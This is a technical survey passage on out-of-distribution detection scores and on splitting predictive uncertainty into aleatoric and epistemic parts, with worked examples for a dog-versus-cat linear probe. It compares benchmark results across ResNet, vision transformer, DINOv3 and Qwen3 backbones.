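The top-probability score is minus the largest class probability, S(x) = −max_c p_c(x). Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, also try the entropy of the probabilities, S(x) = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x), which uses the probability of every class. For a two-class probe, both scores depend only on how far the probability is from 0.5, so they rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. Both give a low out-of-distribution score to a sparrow that a dog-versus-cat probe classifies as a dog with probability 0.97.

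Softmax throws away the overall level of the logits. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a top probability of 0.88. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced for OOD detection in 2020, keeps that level:

S(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

The energy score is −2.1 for logits (2, 0) and −12.1 for logits (12, 10), so the input with larger logits looks much more familiar. The score is based on the idea that a network usually produces larger logits for the kinds of input it was trained on.

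The energy score can be badly misleading for a simple two-class probe, such as one that separates cats from dogs. Such a probe often has a single logit z for "dog", which is equivalent to fixing the cat logit at 0. The energy score is then −log(1 + exp(z)), which falls as z rises, so an obvious dog looks familiar and an obvious cat looks unfamiliar. Using z/2 for dog and −z/2 for cat removes this asymmetry without changing the probabilities, but the energy score then ranks inputs exactly as the top probability does. Energy can add information beyond the top probability only if the probe learns a separate logit for each class.

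Some detectors alter the activations before computing the logits. ReAct clips unusually large activations, while ASH removes the smaller activations and rescales the rest. Researchers usually combine each method with the energy score.

### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can also ignore the logits and measure how far a representation lies from the ID data. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2018. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of representations and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. To build it, the experimenter first computes the mean representation μ_c of each class. Subtracting from every training representation the mean of its own class leaves a set of deviations, and the covariance matrix Σ of those deviations describes the shared shape. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to that shape:

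S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose the ID data form a single class in a two-dimensional representation, with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance, 2, from the mean. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared coordinate by the variance along its axis, so (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1 and (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. If the ID data are Gaussian, about 61% of them score above 1 but only about one in 3,000 scores above 16, so (0, 2) is far more unusual than (2, 0).

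Jie Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection. They fit a second Gaussian to all the ID data without regard to class, and subtract the distance under it from the class-conditional distance:

S_rel(x) = S(x) − (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ_all⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Suppose the example has two classes with the same variances as before, dogs centred at (3, 0) and cats at (−3, 0). With equal numbers of each, the variance of all the data is 13 along the first axis and still 0.25 along the second. The point (0, 2) has a class-conditional score of 18.25, but after the subtraction its relative score is 2.25, the same as that of (0, 0), the point midway between dogs and cats. The second axis has no effect on the relative score because it doesn't help to tell dogs from cats. This is useful if the axis reflects something irrelevant, such as lighting, but the relative score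 will miss the sparrow if it is unusual only along that axis.

Barkley and colleagues use the label-free version, which keeps only the Gaussian fitted to all the data. It suits unlabeled collections such as user prompts. However, it gives the point midway between dogs and cats a score of 0, the score for the most familiar inputs, even if the classes are so far apart that no real dog or cat lies near that point.

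### When a probe has few observations

The covariance matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, when there are fewer observations than dimensions. Suppose the dog-versus-cat probe has 40 observations and each representation has 1,024 entries. After subtracting the two class means, the observations vary in at most 38 independent directions. Their estimated variance in the other 986 directions is zero, so the formula would have to divide by zero.

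In the two-dimensional example, this is like letting the variance of 0.25 shrink toward zero. The score of (0, 2) then grows without limit, and so does the score of any point even slightly off the first axis. A new dog photograph will almost certainly differ from the observations in some of the 986 directions, so the detector would reject it along with the sparrow.

Regularisation solves this by adding a small positive number ε to the variance in every direction, which replaces Σ with Σ + εI. If ε = 1 in the two-dimensional example, the variances become 5 and 1.25, and the scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 16 to 0.8 and 3.2. A very large ε turns the score into ordinary Euclidean distance, apart from a constant factor. With a very small ε, the directions in which the observations happened not to vary dominate the score. The choice therefore matters a great deal, and 40 observations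 give the experimenter little basis for making it. (The regularised distance is closely related to the variance of a Gaussian process, the model behind Gaussian process probes.)

Another option is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the data vary most. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl and colleagues keep 512 directions and still regularise with ε = 0.001. An experimenter with thousands of unlabelled dog and cat photographs could also estimate the covariance from them, although the detector would then treat those photographs as familiar, as well as the probe's 40 observations.

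This problem mostly doesn't arise on the standard benchmarks. ImageNet has far more training images than any common backbone has dimensions, so a good Mahalanobis result there is only weak evidence that the score would work for a probe with 40 observations.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

Nearest-neighbour scores don't require estimating how the training representations are distributed. In the simplest form, which Genç and colleagues use, S(x) is the squared distance from φ(x) to the closest training representation. In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues popularised a version that uses the k-th closest instead, often after scaling every representation to length 1. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a stray training example. Benchmark studies try values of k up to 1,000, but k can't exceed 40 for a probe with 40 observations.

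In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours as a trade-off. Mahalanobis distance compresses the training data into a few statistics but relies on the Gaussian assumption. Nearest neighbours can handle representations distributed in any shape, but the detector has to store the training representations. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 2,048-dimensional representations, these take up roughly 10 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the class means and covariance. Zhang and colleagues add that stored representations may expose the training data to privacy attacks. Storage is hardly a concern for a probe with only 40 vectors.

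Yahiaoui and colleagues group the training inputs of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each monitored feature in each cluster. One version of their score counts how many of a new input's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster.

ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a hybrid of output scores and distances. It uses PCA to find the main directions of variation in the ID data, then measures the length r(x) of the part of the representation that lies outside them. Multiplying r(x) by a constant α puts it on the same scale as the logits. The constant is the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average r. ViM then treats αr(x) as the logit of an extra "none of these" class and uses that class's softmax probability as the score. This ranks inputs in the same order as

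S(x) = αr(x) − log Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

which is the scaled leftover plus the energy score. An input can therefore look OOD because its representation points in a new direction, because its logits are small, or both. With 40 observations, the leftover part can be almost zero for the observations themselves, which makes α enormous, so ViM also needs plenty of ID data.

| Score | What it uses | ID data needed to build it |
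|---|---|---|
| Top probability, entropy, energy | Classifier's outputs | None beyond the classifier's own training data |
| Class-conditional and relative Mahalanobis | Representations | Labelled |
| Label-free Mahalanobis | Representations | Unlabelled |
| Nearest neighbour | Representations | Unlabelled, and the detector must store them |
| ViM | Representations and outputs | Unlabelled |

### The same network with two training recipes

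In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on their own benchmark. The middle columns of the next table show their results for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. The right-hand columns show results from a September 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe from the TorchVision software library. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the near-OOD or far-OOD datasets, which are the same in both studies.

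| Score | Near-OOD, original recipe | Far-OOD, original recipe | Near-OOD, newer recipe | Far-OOD, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.725 | 0.815 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.544 | 0.514 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.937 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.808 | 0.882 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.706 | 0.887 |
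| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.650 | 0.923 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.360 or 0.680 | 0.300 or 0.758 |

(The newer study tested two variants of ASH.)

With the original recipe, ASH is the best of these scores and Mahalanobis is the worst, close to chance on near-OOD data. With the newer recipe, Mahalanobis is the best on far-OOD data, while energy is close to chance. On handwritten digits, energy has an AUROC of 0.165, so it gives an ordinary ImageNet photograph a more OOD-like score than a digit about five times out of six. The two studies also differ in some details, such as the newer one fitting its detectors on 20% of the ImageNet training images. But both build on the same benchmark software, and such differences seem unlikely to explain reversals this large.

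Zhang and colleagues had already found that no method performs best in every setting. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours reached 0.906 and ASH only 0.753, whereas ASH did better than nearest neighbours on ImageNet. ASH and ReAct also did much worse with a vision transformer than with a ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis did better. Zhang and colleagues suspected that most scores suited convolutional networks because researchers had designed them on such networks.

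### 56 versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the effect of training much more thoroughly. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, which were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. The eight OOD datasets ranged from SSB-hard and NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic images. They also re-tuned the detectors' settings for each network so that the original recipe would have no unfair advantage.

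Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Here, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2% (a rank correlation of 0.38), then fell above that (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, so the rise may be an effect of that training rather than of accuracy itself. The fall was very small on average but pronounced for ReAct and for SCALE, a detector similar to ASH.

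The choice of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained the next largest share, 21%, because a detector could do well with one network and poorly with another. Neither the network nor the detector alone explained nearly as much. Without the near-OOD datasets, which are difficult for every detector, the combination's share rose to 33%.

Krumpl and colleagues trace much of this to training recipes that blend images or otherwise discourage overconfidence. These recipes leave fewer active features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the logits of ID and OOD inputs overlap more. This would explain the energy score's results in the table. ReAct, ASH and SCALE depend on particular activation patterns, and all three did best or nearly best with the original network. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, so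 a specialised detector can be a good choice if someone has tested it on the network being used. For networks with unusual recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend distances or feature statistics, such as relative Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers, also did well, losing only 1.7 percentage points on average relative to the original network.

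The study also tested whether detectors confuse OOD inputs with ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This was largely true for the top-probability score, whose AUROC was 0.907 when the ID inputs were correctly classified and 0.677 when they were misclassified. Nearest neighbours had a smaller gap, 0.891 against 0.840, and GRAM had none, with 0.897 on both. GRAM was also no better than chance at spotting the classifier's mistakes. The top probability is therefore the better choice for catching wrong answers, while GRAM may be better for finding new kinds of input.

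Some changes to training improve detection. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in their study. The AUROC of the top-probability score rose less, from 0.760 to 0.775. Genç and colleagues compared four training objectives on a small ResNet and found that cross-entropy, the usual one, gave the most consistent detection. However, they paired each objective with a score that suited it, such as a nearest-neighbour score for networks trained to place images of the same class close together. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the score.

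### Feature normalisation

Detection with Mahalanobis distance can vary a lot in quality, even among strong networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two vision transformers on NINCO. SwinV2-B had higher ImageNet accuracy than the other network (87.1% against 84.5%) but a worse FPR95 (58.2% against 31.3%).

Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the representations. If a class's representations followed a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances, because random deviations in so many directions largely average out. The less accurate network roughly fits this prediction, but in SwinV2-B, lengths vary widely both within and between classes. Long representations got OOD-like scores and short ones got ID-like scores, whether or not the image was OOD. Many OOD images had short representations,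 so the detector missed them. To check that length was responsible, Müller and Hein stretched the OOD representations, which improved detection, and shrank them, which made it worse.

This also helps explain the failures on plain black and grey images in NINCO's unit tests. Images with so little variation often produce weak activations, and therefore representations with a small norm, which the detector accepts as in-distribution.

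The remedy is to divide each representation by its length, φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, before estimating the means and covariance, so that only its direction matters. Normalisation also brought the classes closer to the shared covariance that the method assumes. The average deviation of each class's variances from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B, and stayed at 0.05 for the network that already fitted this assumption. Across 44 ImageNet models, normalisation consistently improved detection, and the best FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%.

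Later tests by Krumpl and colleagues gave mostly similar results, though the gains were uneven. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, normalisation raised the average Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.638 to 0.805. On ImageNet-1K, it rose from 0.862 to 0.895 with one vision transformer but only from 0.898 to 0.899 with the newer ResNet-50, where a gain on near-OOD data offset losses elsewhere. In one clear failure, with a Swin transformer and small pictures of clothing as the OOD data, FPR95 rose from 40% to 82%, so length can evidently carry useful information too.

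A compromise is to adjust the lengths without removing them entirely. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) does this with a single setting, chosen from ID data alone, and reports better results than fixed normalisation in most cases. It also finds that how well Mahalanobis distance works varies with two properties of the ID representations, both of which can be measured without OOD data. The first is the number of directions in which the representations vary around a given point, and the second is how quickly within-class variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest.

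### Choosing a layer

Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance from several layers, but later work has mostly used only the last layer before the logits. That layer is specialised for the ID classes, so it may discard details that would reveal an OOD input. The best weighting of the layers depends on the OOD dataset, so Krumpl and colleagues looked for a way to use all layers without choosing among them.

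PRISM averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the result to length 1, and joins the layers into one vector. PCA reduces this vector to 512 dimensions. The score multiplies the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance within those dimensions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. PRISM fits everything on ID data. Scaling each layer keeps those with large activations from dominating the rest, and leaving it out lowered the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.879.

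Across natural, medical and industrial images, PRISM averaged 0.939, compared with 0.891 for normalised Mahalanobis distance and 0.708 for the top probability. Of the two parts of its score, the distance within the main dimensions did better on ImageNet-1K, reaching 0.899 by itself compared with 0.764 for the leftover part. The leftover part did better on medical images, with 0.957 compared with 0.914 for the distance. A change of scanner or tissue may well show up in directions that hardly vary in the ID data, while an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph mostly recombines familiar features.

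Using every layer hurts detection on the hardest natural images. On SSB-hard with the newer ResNet-50, PRISM scored 0.688, while relative Mahalanobis on the last layer scored 0.755. The classes in SSB-hard are very close in meaning to ImageNet's, so the early layers probably add more noise than useful information.

Researchers who fit probes often choose the layer where the probe is most accurate, but these results give no evidence that this layer is also the best for detection.

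### Larger frozen backbones

The networks so far were mostly trained on the ID classes. Zhang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose backbone by fitting a linear probe to DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels. They compared this probe with a network of the same size trained on ImageNet with labels. With the top-probability and largest-logit scores, the DINOv2 probe was better in every detection test and also classified ImageNet more accurately. CLIP, used without a probe, was clearly better than the labelled network only on far-OOD data.

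Barkley and colleagues (May 2026) found that the choice between label-free Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED, a diffusion-based score, mattered less as the backbone grew, although the two scores work very differently. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the ID representations, which takes about two minutes on one GPU. The model estimates the slope and curvature of the log ID density at a given representation, and ReSCOPED divides the squared slope by the curvature. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this ratio is ‖φ(x)‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical points. Real representations aren't Gaussian, so the detector learns which values are usual for ID data and flags the others.

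With 200 ImageNet classes as ID and the largest DINOv3 network as the backbone, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO without using class labels. ReSCOPED reached 0.855 and 0.910. Averaged over the two datasets, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.093 with the smallest network to 0.037 with the middle one and 0.005 with the largest. ReSCOPED was ahead only with the middle network.

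These figures are not comparable with the ImageNet-1K results above because detection is easier with 200 ID classes. Many SSB-hard images contain an object from the full thousand classes, but fewer contain one from the 200. A fairer comparison is the small ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same 200 classes. Its top-probability score averaged 0.833 on the same two near-OOD datasets, compared with 0.707 for label-free Mahalanobis distance with the smallest DINOv3. Only the largest DINOv3, at 0.887, was clearly better than the ResNet-18. A frozen backbone can therefore replace training on the ID classes only if it is strong, and DINOv3's pretraining data may have included many of the OOD classes.

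Larger models did not always detect OOD data better. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.997 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.983 with the largest, though the smallest model's score left almost no room for improvement.

The text results are less tidy:

| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
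| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two scores again converge, most visibly on SST, where the gap falls from 0.163 with BERT to 0.002 with the largest Qwen3. But the best SST result in the table comes from BERT, the oldest and weakest language model of the four. Topic or style can be enough to tell the corpora apart in this test, so a better understanding of the sentences may not add much. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.981 on SST, higher than anything in the table. On CLINC150, larger models help a lot, and the largest Qwen3 beat the best fine-tuned BERT, which reached 0.821.

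Even on CLINC150, the method produces many false alarms. With out-of-scope requests as the positive class, Mahalanobis distance computed from the largest Qwen3 model's representations had an AUPR of 0.683, compared with 0.447 for BERT. Random guessing would give about 0.18 on the standard test set.

The evidence for convergence covers only two scores and two families of modern backbones, so it does not show that every score would do equally well. Barkley and colleagues did not test the top probability or energy, the scores that a probe provides most directly. They also fitted their detectors on ordinary ID training sets, which are much larger than the few dozen observations a probe may have.

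Both scores need little enough extra computation to run before a language model starts to answer, since the model already computes the representations while reading the prompt. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds with the largest Qwen3 model. Barkley and colleagues also applied it after every token of a request, using the average of the representations up to that point. The early scores were unstable because the detector had been trained on averages over whole requests, which differ greatly from averages over the first few tokens. In their example, the score of an in-scope request settled below the alarm threshold as more tokens arrived, while the score of an out-of-scope request stayed above it for most of the request's length.

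## How predictive uncertainty is divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts

Many probes can fit the same 40 photographs of dogs and cats about equally well. Their predictions will mostly be similar for another ordinary dog but may differ widely for a sparrow. The scores in the previous section can't measure this disagreement, because each is computed from a single probe or from the representations alone. The predictions of all the plausible probes for one input form a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over predicted probabilities, and its spread can serve as a detection score.

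*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces the usual formula for this spread to 2011 work by Neil Houlsby and colleagues on active learning, which involves choosing the examples most worth labelling.

### Deriving the entropy decomposition

Suppose there are M equally plausible probes, and probe m assigns probability p_m(y) to label y for a given input. Their average prediction is p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y). The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y). With two labels and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when one label is certain, to log 2 ≈ 0.693, when both are equally likely.

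The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Because p̄ is an average over probes,

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log p̄(y)

Replacing log p̄(y) with log p_m(y) − log(p_m(y)/p̄(y)) splits this into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log(p_m(y)/p̄(y))

The first term, the average entropy of the individual probes, is the aleatoric part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one predictor removes all uncertainty about which predictor is right, so any uncertainty left in its prediction must be aleatoric. The term is an average because we don't know which predictor to fix.

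The second term, the epistemic part, measures how far each probe's prediction lies from the average prediction, and it is zero exactly when all the probes agree. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of probe, which is how much we would learn, on average, about which probe is right if we knew the true label. For example, if one probe assigns nearly all its probability to "dog" and another to "cat", knowing the label would leave little doubt about which of them is right.

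### Two probes and three inputs

| Input | Probe A, "dog" | Probe B, "dog" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden animal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sparrow, probes disagree | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Sparrow, probes agree | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

The half-hidden animal and the first sparrow have the same average probability, 0.5, and so the same total entropy. The decomposition distinguishes them because each probe is nearly certain about the sparrow (an entropy of 0.056), so almost all the uncertainty about the sparrow comes from disagreement between the probes.

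The method fails in the third row because both probes extrapolated in the same direction. The epistemic part is therefore zero, so it doesn't distinguish the sparrow from a clear photograph of a dog.

The argument for using the epistemic part as a detection score is that all plausible probes must fit the observations, so they can't differ much near those observations but can disagree elsewhere. This requires the probes to vary enough, and in ways that change their predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Probes can also disagree about an ordinary dog near the dividing line, because 40 observations don't fix the line exactly. That disagreement is real epistemic uncertainty, but a detector that relies on it will wrongly flag the dog as out-of-distribution.

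### Bootstrapped probes and ensembles

Bootstrapping produces several probes from one frozen backbone with little compute. The experimenter draws 40 photographs at random from the original 40, with replacement, fits a probe, and repeats the process many times. Each draw contains about 25 different photographs. Restarting the training from new random weights may not produce different probes, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution.

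That penalty also makes the bootstrapped probes miss some unusual inputs. If it applies to the squared weights, the best solution has zero weight in every direction at right angles to all the observations. With 40 observations and 1,024 dimensions, there are at least 984 independent directions of this kind. If a sparrow is unusual only in those directions, the probes give the same answers as they would for a sparrow that isn't unusual.

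Linear probes can also agree more on inputs that are farther away. Suppose two probes without intercepts assign an input logits of 1 and 2 for "dog", which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. The epistemic part is 0.018. For an input five times as far out in the same direction, the logits are 5 and 10, both probabilities exceed 0.99, and the epistemic part falls to 0.002. The logits are farther apart, but converting them to probabilities compresses the difference.

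A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five according to Valdenegro-Toro, each trained in full from different random starting weights. The networks usually reach different solutions of similar quality. Because each learns its own representation, their predictions can differ in ways that those of probes on a shared backbone cannot. But training them takes more compute than training probes on a frozen backbone.

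*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) includes the shallow ensemble, which has several output heads on one backbone and needs less compute than a full ensemble. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use ten linear heads in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. These heads are close to a set of probes and share their main weakness, which is that if the backbone places a sparrow's representation among those of dogs, every head will probably classify it as a dog.

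### Dropout

Dropout switches off activations at random during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time and treats each pass through the network as the output of a different predictor. Hofman and colleagues use 100 passes and a dropout probability of 50%.

Dropout at a rate of one half on a linear probe's input, with the surviving entries doubled to keep the average the same, gives the logit a variance of Σ_i w_i² φ_i(x)², where w_i is the weight on entry i. This formula has no term for distance to the observations, and the variance does not automatically shrink as observations are added. The probes disagree most about inputs with large activations in heavily weighted entries, whether or not those inputs are familiar, so a black image with weak activations produces little disagreement.

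Valdenegro-Toro's toy comparisons show a related problem. When dropout was used to fit a noisy sine curve, its uncertainty stayed about the same as the training set grew. That makes it hard to call epistemic, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Dropout's uncertainty did fall with more data when the task was to separate two half-moon shapes.

### Last-layer Laplace approximation

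The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained probe and estimates how much its weights could change without fitting the observations much worse. It treats the weights as Gaussian, centred on their trained values. For a logistic probe, their covariance is

A = (Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where φ_i is the representation of observation i, p_i is the trained probe's probability of "dog" for it, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The logit for a new input then has variance φ(x)ᵀ A φ(x).

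In directions without observations, the sum contributes nothing and the variance of the weights stays at 1/λ. Plausible probes therefore differ most in the directions that bootstrapped probes do not use. The formula closely resembles the regularised Mahalanobis distance, and λ is as hard to choose from 40 observations as ε.

This also prevents much of the false agreement far from the data. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, the logit's mean and standard deviation grow in proportion. If the two are equal, the predicted probability of "dog" approaches 1 for about 84% of plausible probes and 0 for the other 16%, which predict "cat". The epistemic part then levels off at about 0.44 instead of falling towards zero.

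Representations with a small norm remain a problem. If all the entries of φ(x) are close to zero, so is the variance, apart from any uncertainty about the intercept. The plausible probes then give nearly the same probability, which is set by the intercept and is often near 0.5, so the uncertainty estimates may not distinguish a blank image from an ambiguous image of an animal.

### Gaussian process layers and SNGP

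A Gaussian process layer can make uncertainty depend directly on distance from the observations. It measures the similarity between two representations with a kernel, often exp(−‖φ − φ′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Far from every observation, the similarities are almost zero, so the observations have no influence. The predicted logit returns to its starting average, usually 0, and its variance returns to its starting level. Unlike a linear probe, this model therefore doesn't become more confident as an input moves away. (Gaussian process probes, which call their two parts "alea" and "episteme", use a related model.)

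Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue that a network needs this sensitivity to distance if it is to give the best possible uncertainty estimates in the worst case. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A longer version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), describes the resulting variance as proportional to an input's distance from the training data in the hidden representation.

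That distance is useful only if the representation keeps dissimilar inputs apart. A network trained to separate dogs from cats can discard the features that distinguish a sparrow from a dog, a problem known as feature collapse. SNGP counters this during training with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Together with the shortcut connections in a residual network, this makes distances in the representation roughly reflect distances between inputs.

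A probe on a frozen backbone can use only the Gaussian process layer from this method, because spectral normalisation has to be applied during backbone training. Mucsányi and colleagues also test the layer without spectral normalisation, which is closer to what a probing experiment can do. A broadly pretrained backbone may still separate birds from dogs, but the Gaussian process layer doesn't ensure this.

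### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a second-order distribution in a single pass. For K classes, it produces K positive numbers α_1, …, α_K, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible predictions. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's. The larger the sum, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

With two classes, α = (1, 1) makes every probability of "dog" from 0 to 1 equally plausible, while α = (50, 50) puts nearly all the weight close to 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases. Vacuity, defined as K/Σ_k α_k, is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so it distinguishes ignorance from known ambiguity.

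It is difficult to get small α's for unfamiliar inputs. In the standard version described by Hofman and colleagues, α_k is 1 plus the exponential of an ordinary network output. The training loss constrains the α's only on the training data, so the network can extrapolate to large α's, which indicate strong evidence, for an unfamiliar input such as a sparrow.

The Posterior Network estimates a density for each class in a learned representation. It sets α_k = 1 + N_k q_k(x), where N_k is the number of training examples of class k and q_k(x) is the estimated density of that class at the input. If the density is almost zero for every class, every α_k is close to 1. How well this method works depends on how accurate the density estimates are.

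### DDU and feature density

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues developed, doesn't compare predictors at all. It takes the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output as the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part, it fits a Gaussian to each class's representations and calculates how improbable the new representation is:

S(x) = −log Σ_c π_c N(φ(x); μ_c, Σ_c)

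Here π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's mean and covariance. DDU is therefore close to the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, except that each class has its own covariance. This makes the shortage of observations worse, because with 20 dogs and 20 cats, each covariance matrix captures variation in at most 19 of the 1,024 directions. DDU also uses spectral normalisation during training, which isn't possible with a frozen backbone.

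DDU and the entropy decomposition can give opposite results even when both are computed correctly. For example, a dog of an unusual breed may be far from the 40 observations but so far on the dog side that every plausible probe confidently classifies it as a dog. DDU then gives high epistemic uncertainty because there are no data nearby, while the decomposition gives almost none because the probes agree. DDU's density is the more direct measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while disagreement between probes is closer to measuring whether more observations would change the prediction.

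Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a third category to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They call it domain uncertainty, and it describes how plausible the input is under the training distribution. They would combine the input's density with the label's predicted probability. This avoids using disagreement about labels to judge whether an input belongs to the training distribution. But it depends on a good density estimate, and they acknowledge that generative models sometimes give OOD images a higher density than ID ones.

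### The ceiling on mutual information

Aldomà and colleagues also object that the epistemic part has an upper bound. The average p̄(y) includes p_m(y)/M from probe m, so the ratio p_m(y)/p̄(y) can never exceed M. The epistemic part is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it can't exceed log M. It also can't exceed the total entropy, which is at most log K for K classes.

For five networks and CIFAR-10's ten classes, the limits are log 5 = 1.609 and log 10 = 2.303, so the number of networks sets the tighter limit. For two-class probes, the limit is log 2 = 0.693, however many probes the experimenter fits.

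A ceiling on the scores doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, because compressing them into a narrow range leaves AUROC unchanged if their order stays the same. Detection suffers when many inputs reach the ceiling, since the score then can't separate a slightly unusual input from a completely unfamiliar one, or when ambiguous ID inputs score in the same range as OOD ones.

Their other objection seems more serious for methods based on disagreement, because disagreement within an ensemble doesn't measure uncertainty about predictors the ensemble lacks. If all the members extrapolate confidently to the same prediction, as in the third row of the earlier table, the epistemic part is low and the ceiling is irrelevant.

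### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer and colleagues check mutual information against a list of properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that it should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Mutual information, the epistemic part, is then only 0.28 bits (0.193 nats), and the aleatoric part is 0.72 bits. Two probes that output 0.2 and 0.8 also have an epistemic part of 0.193 nats.

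For a binary label, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the weight is on a probability of 0 for the positive class and half is on a probability of 1. Someone with this belief still knows that the label isn't ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictors more than ignorance.

They also expect the measure to stay the same when all the predictions shift equally. Mutual information does not meet this expectation, since predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 give an epistemic part of 0.020, while 0.8 and 1.0 give 0.075. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a probability of 1.0 rules out "cat", which makes the second disagreement more substantial than the first.

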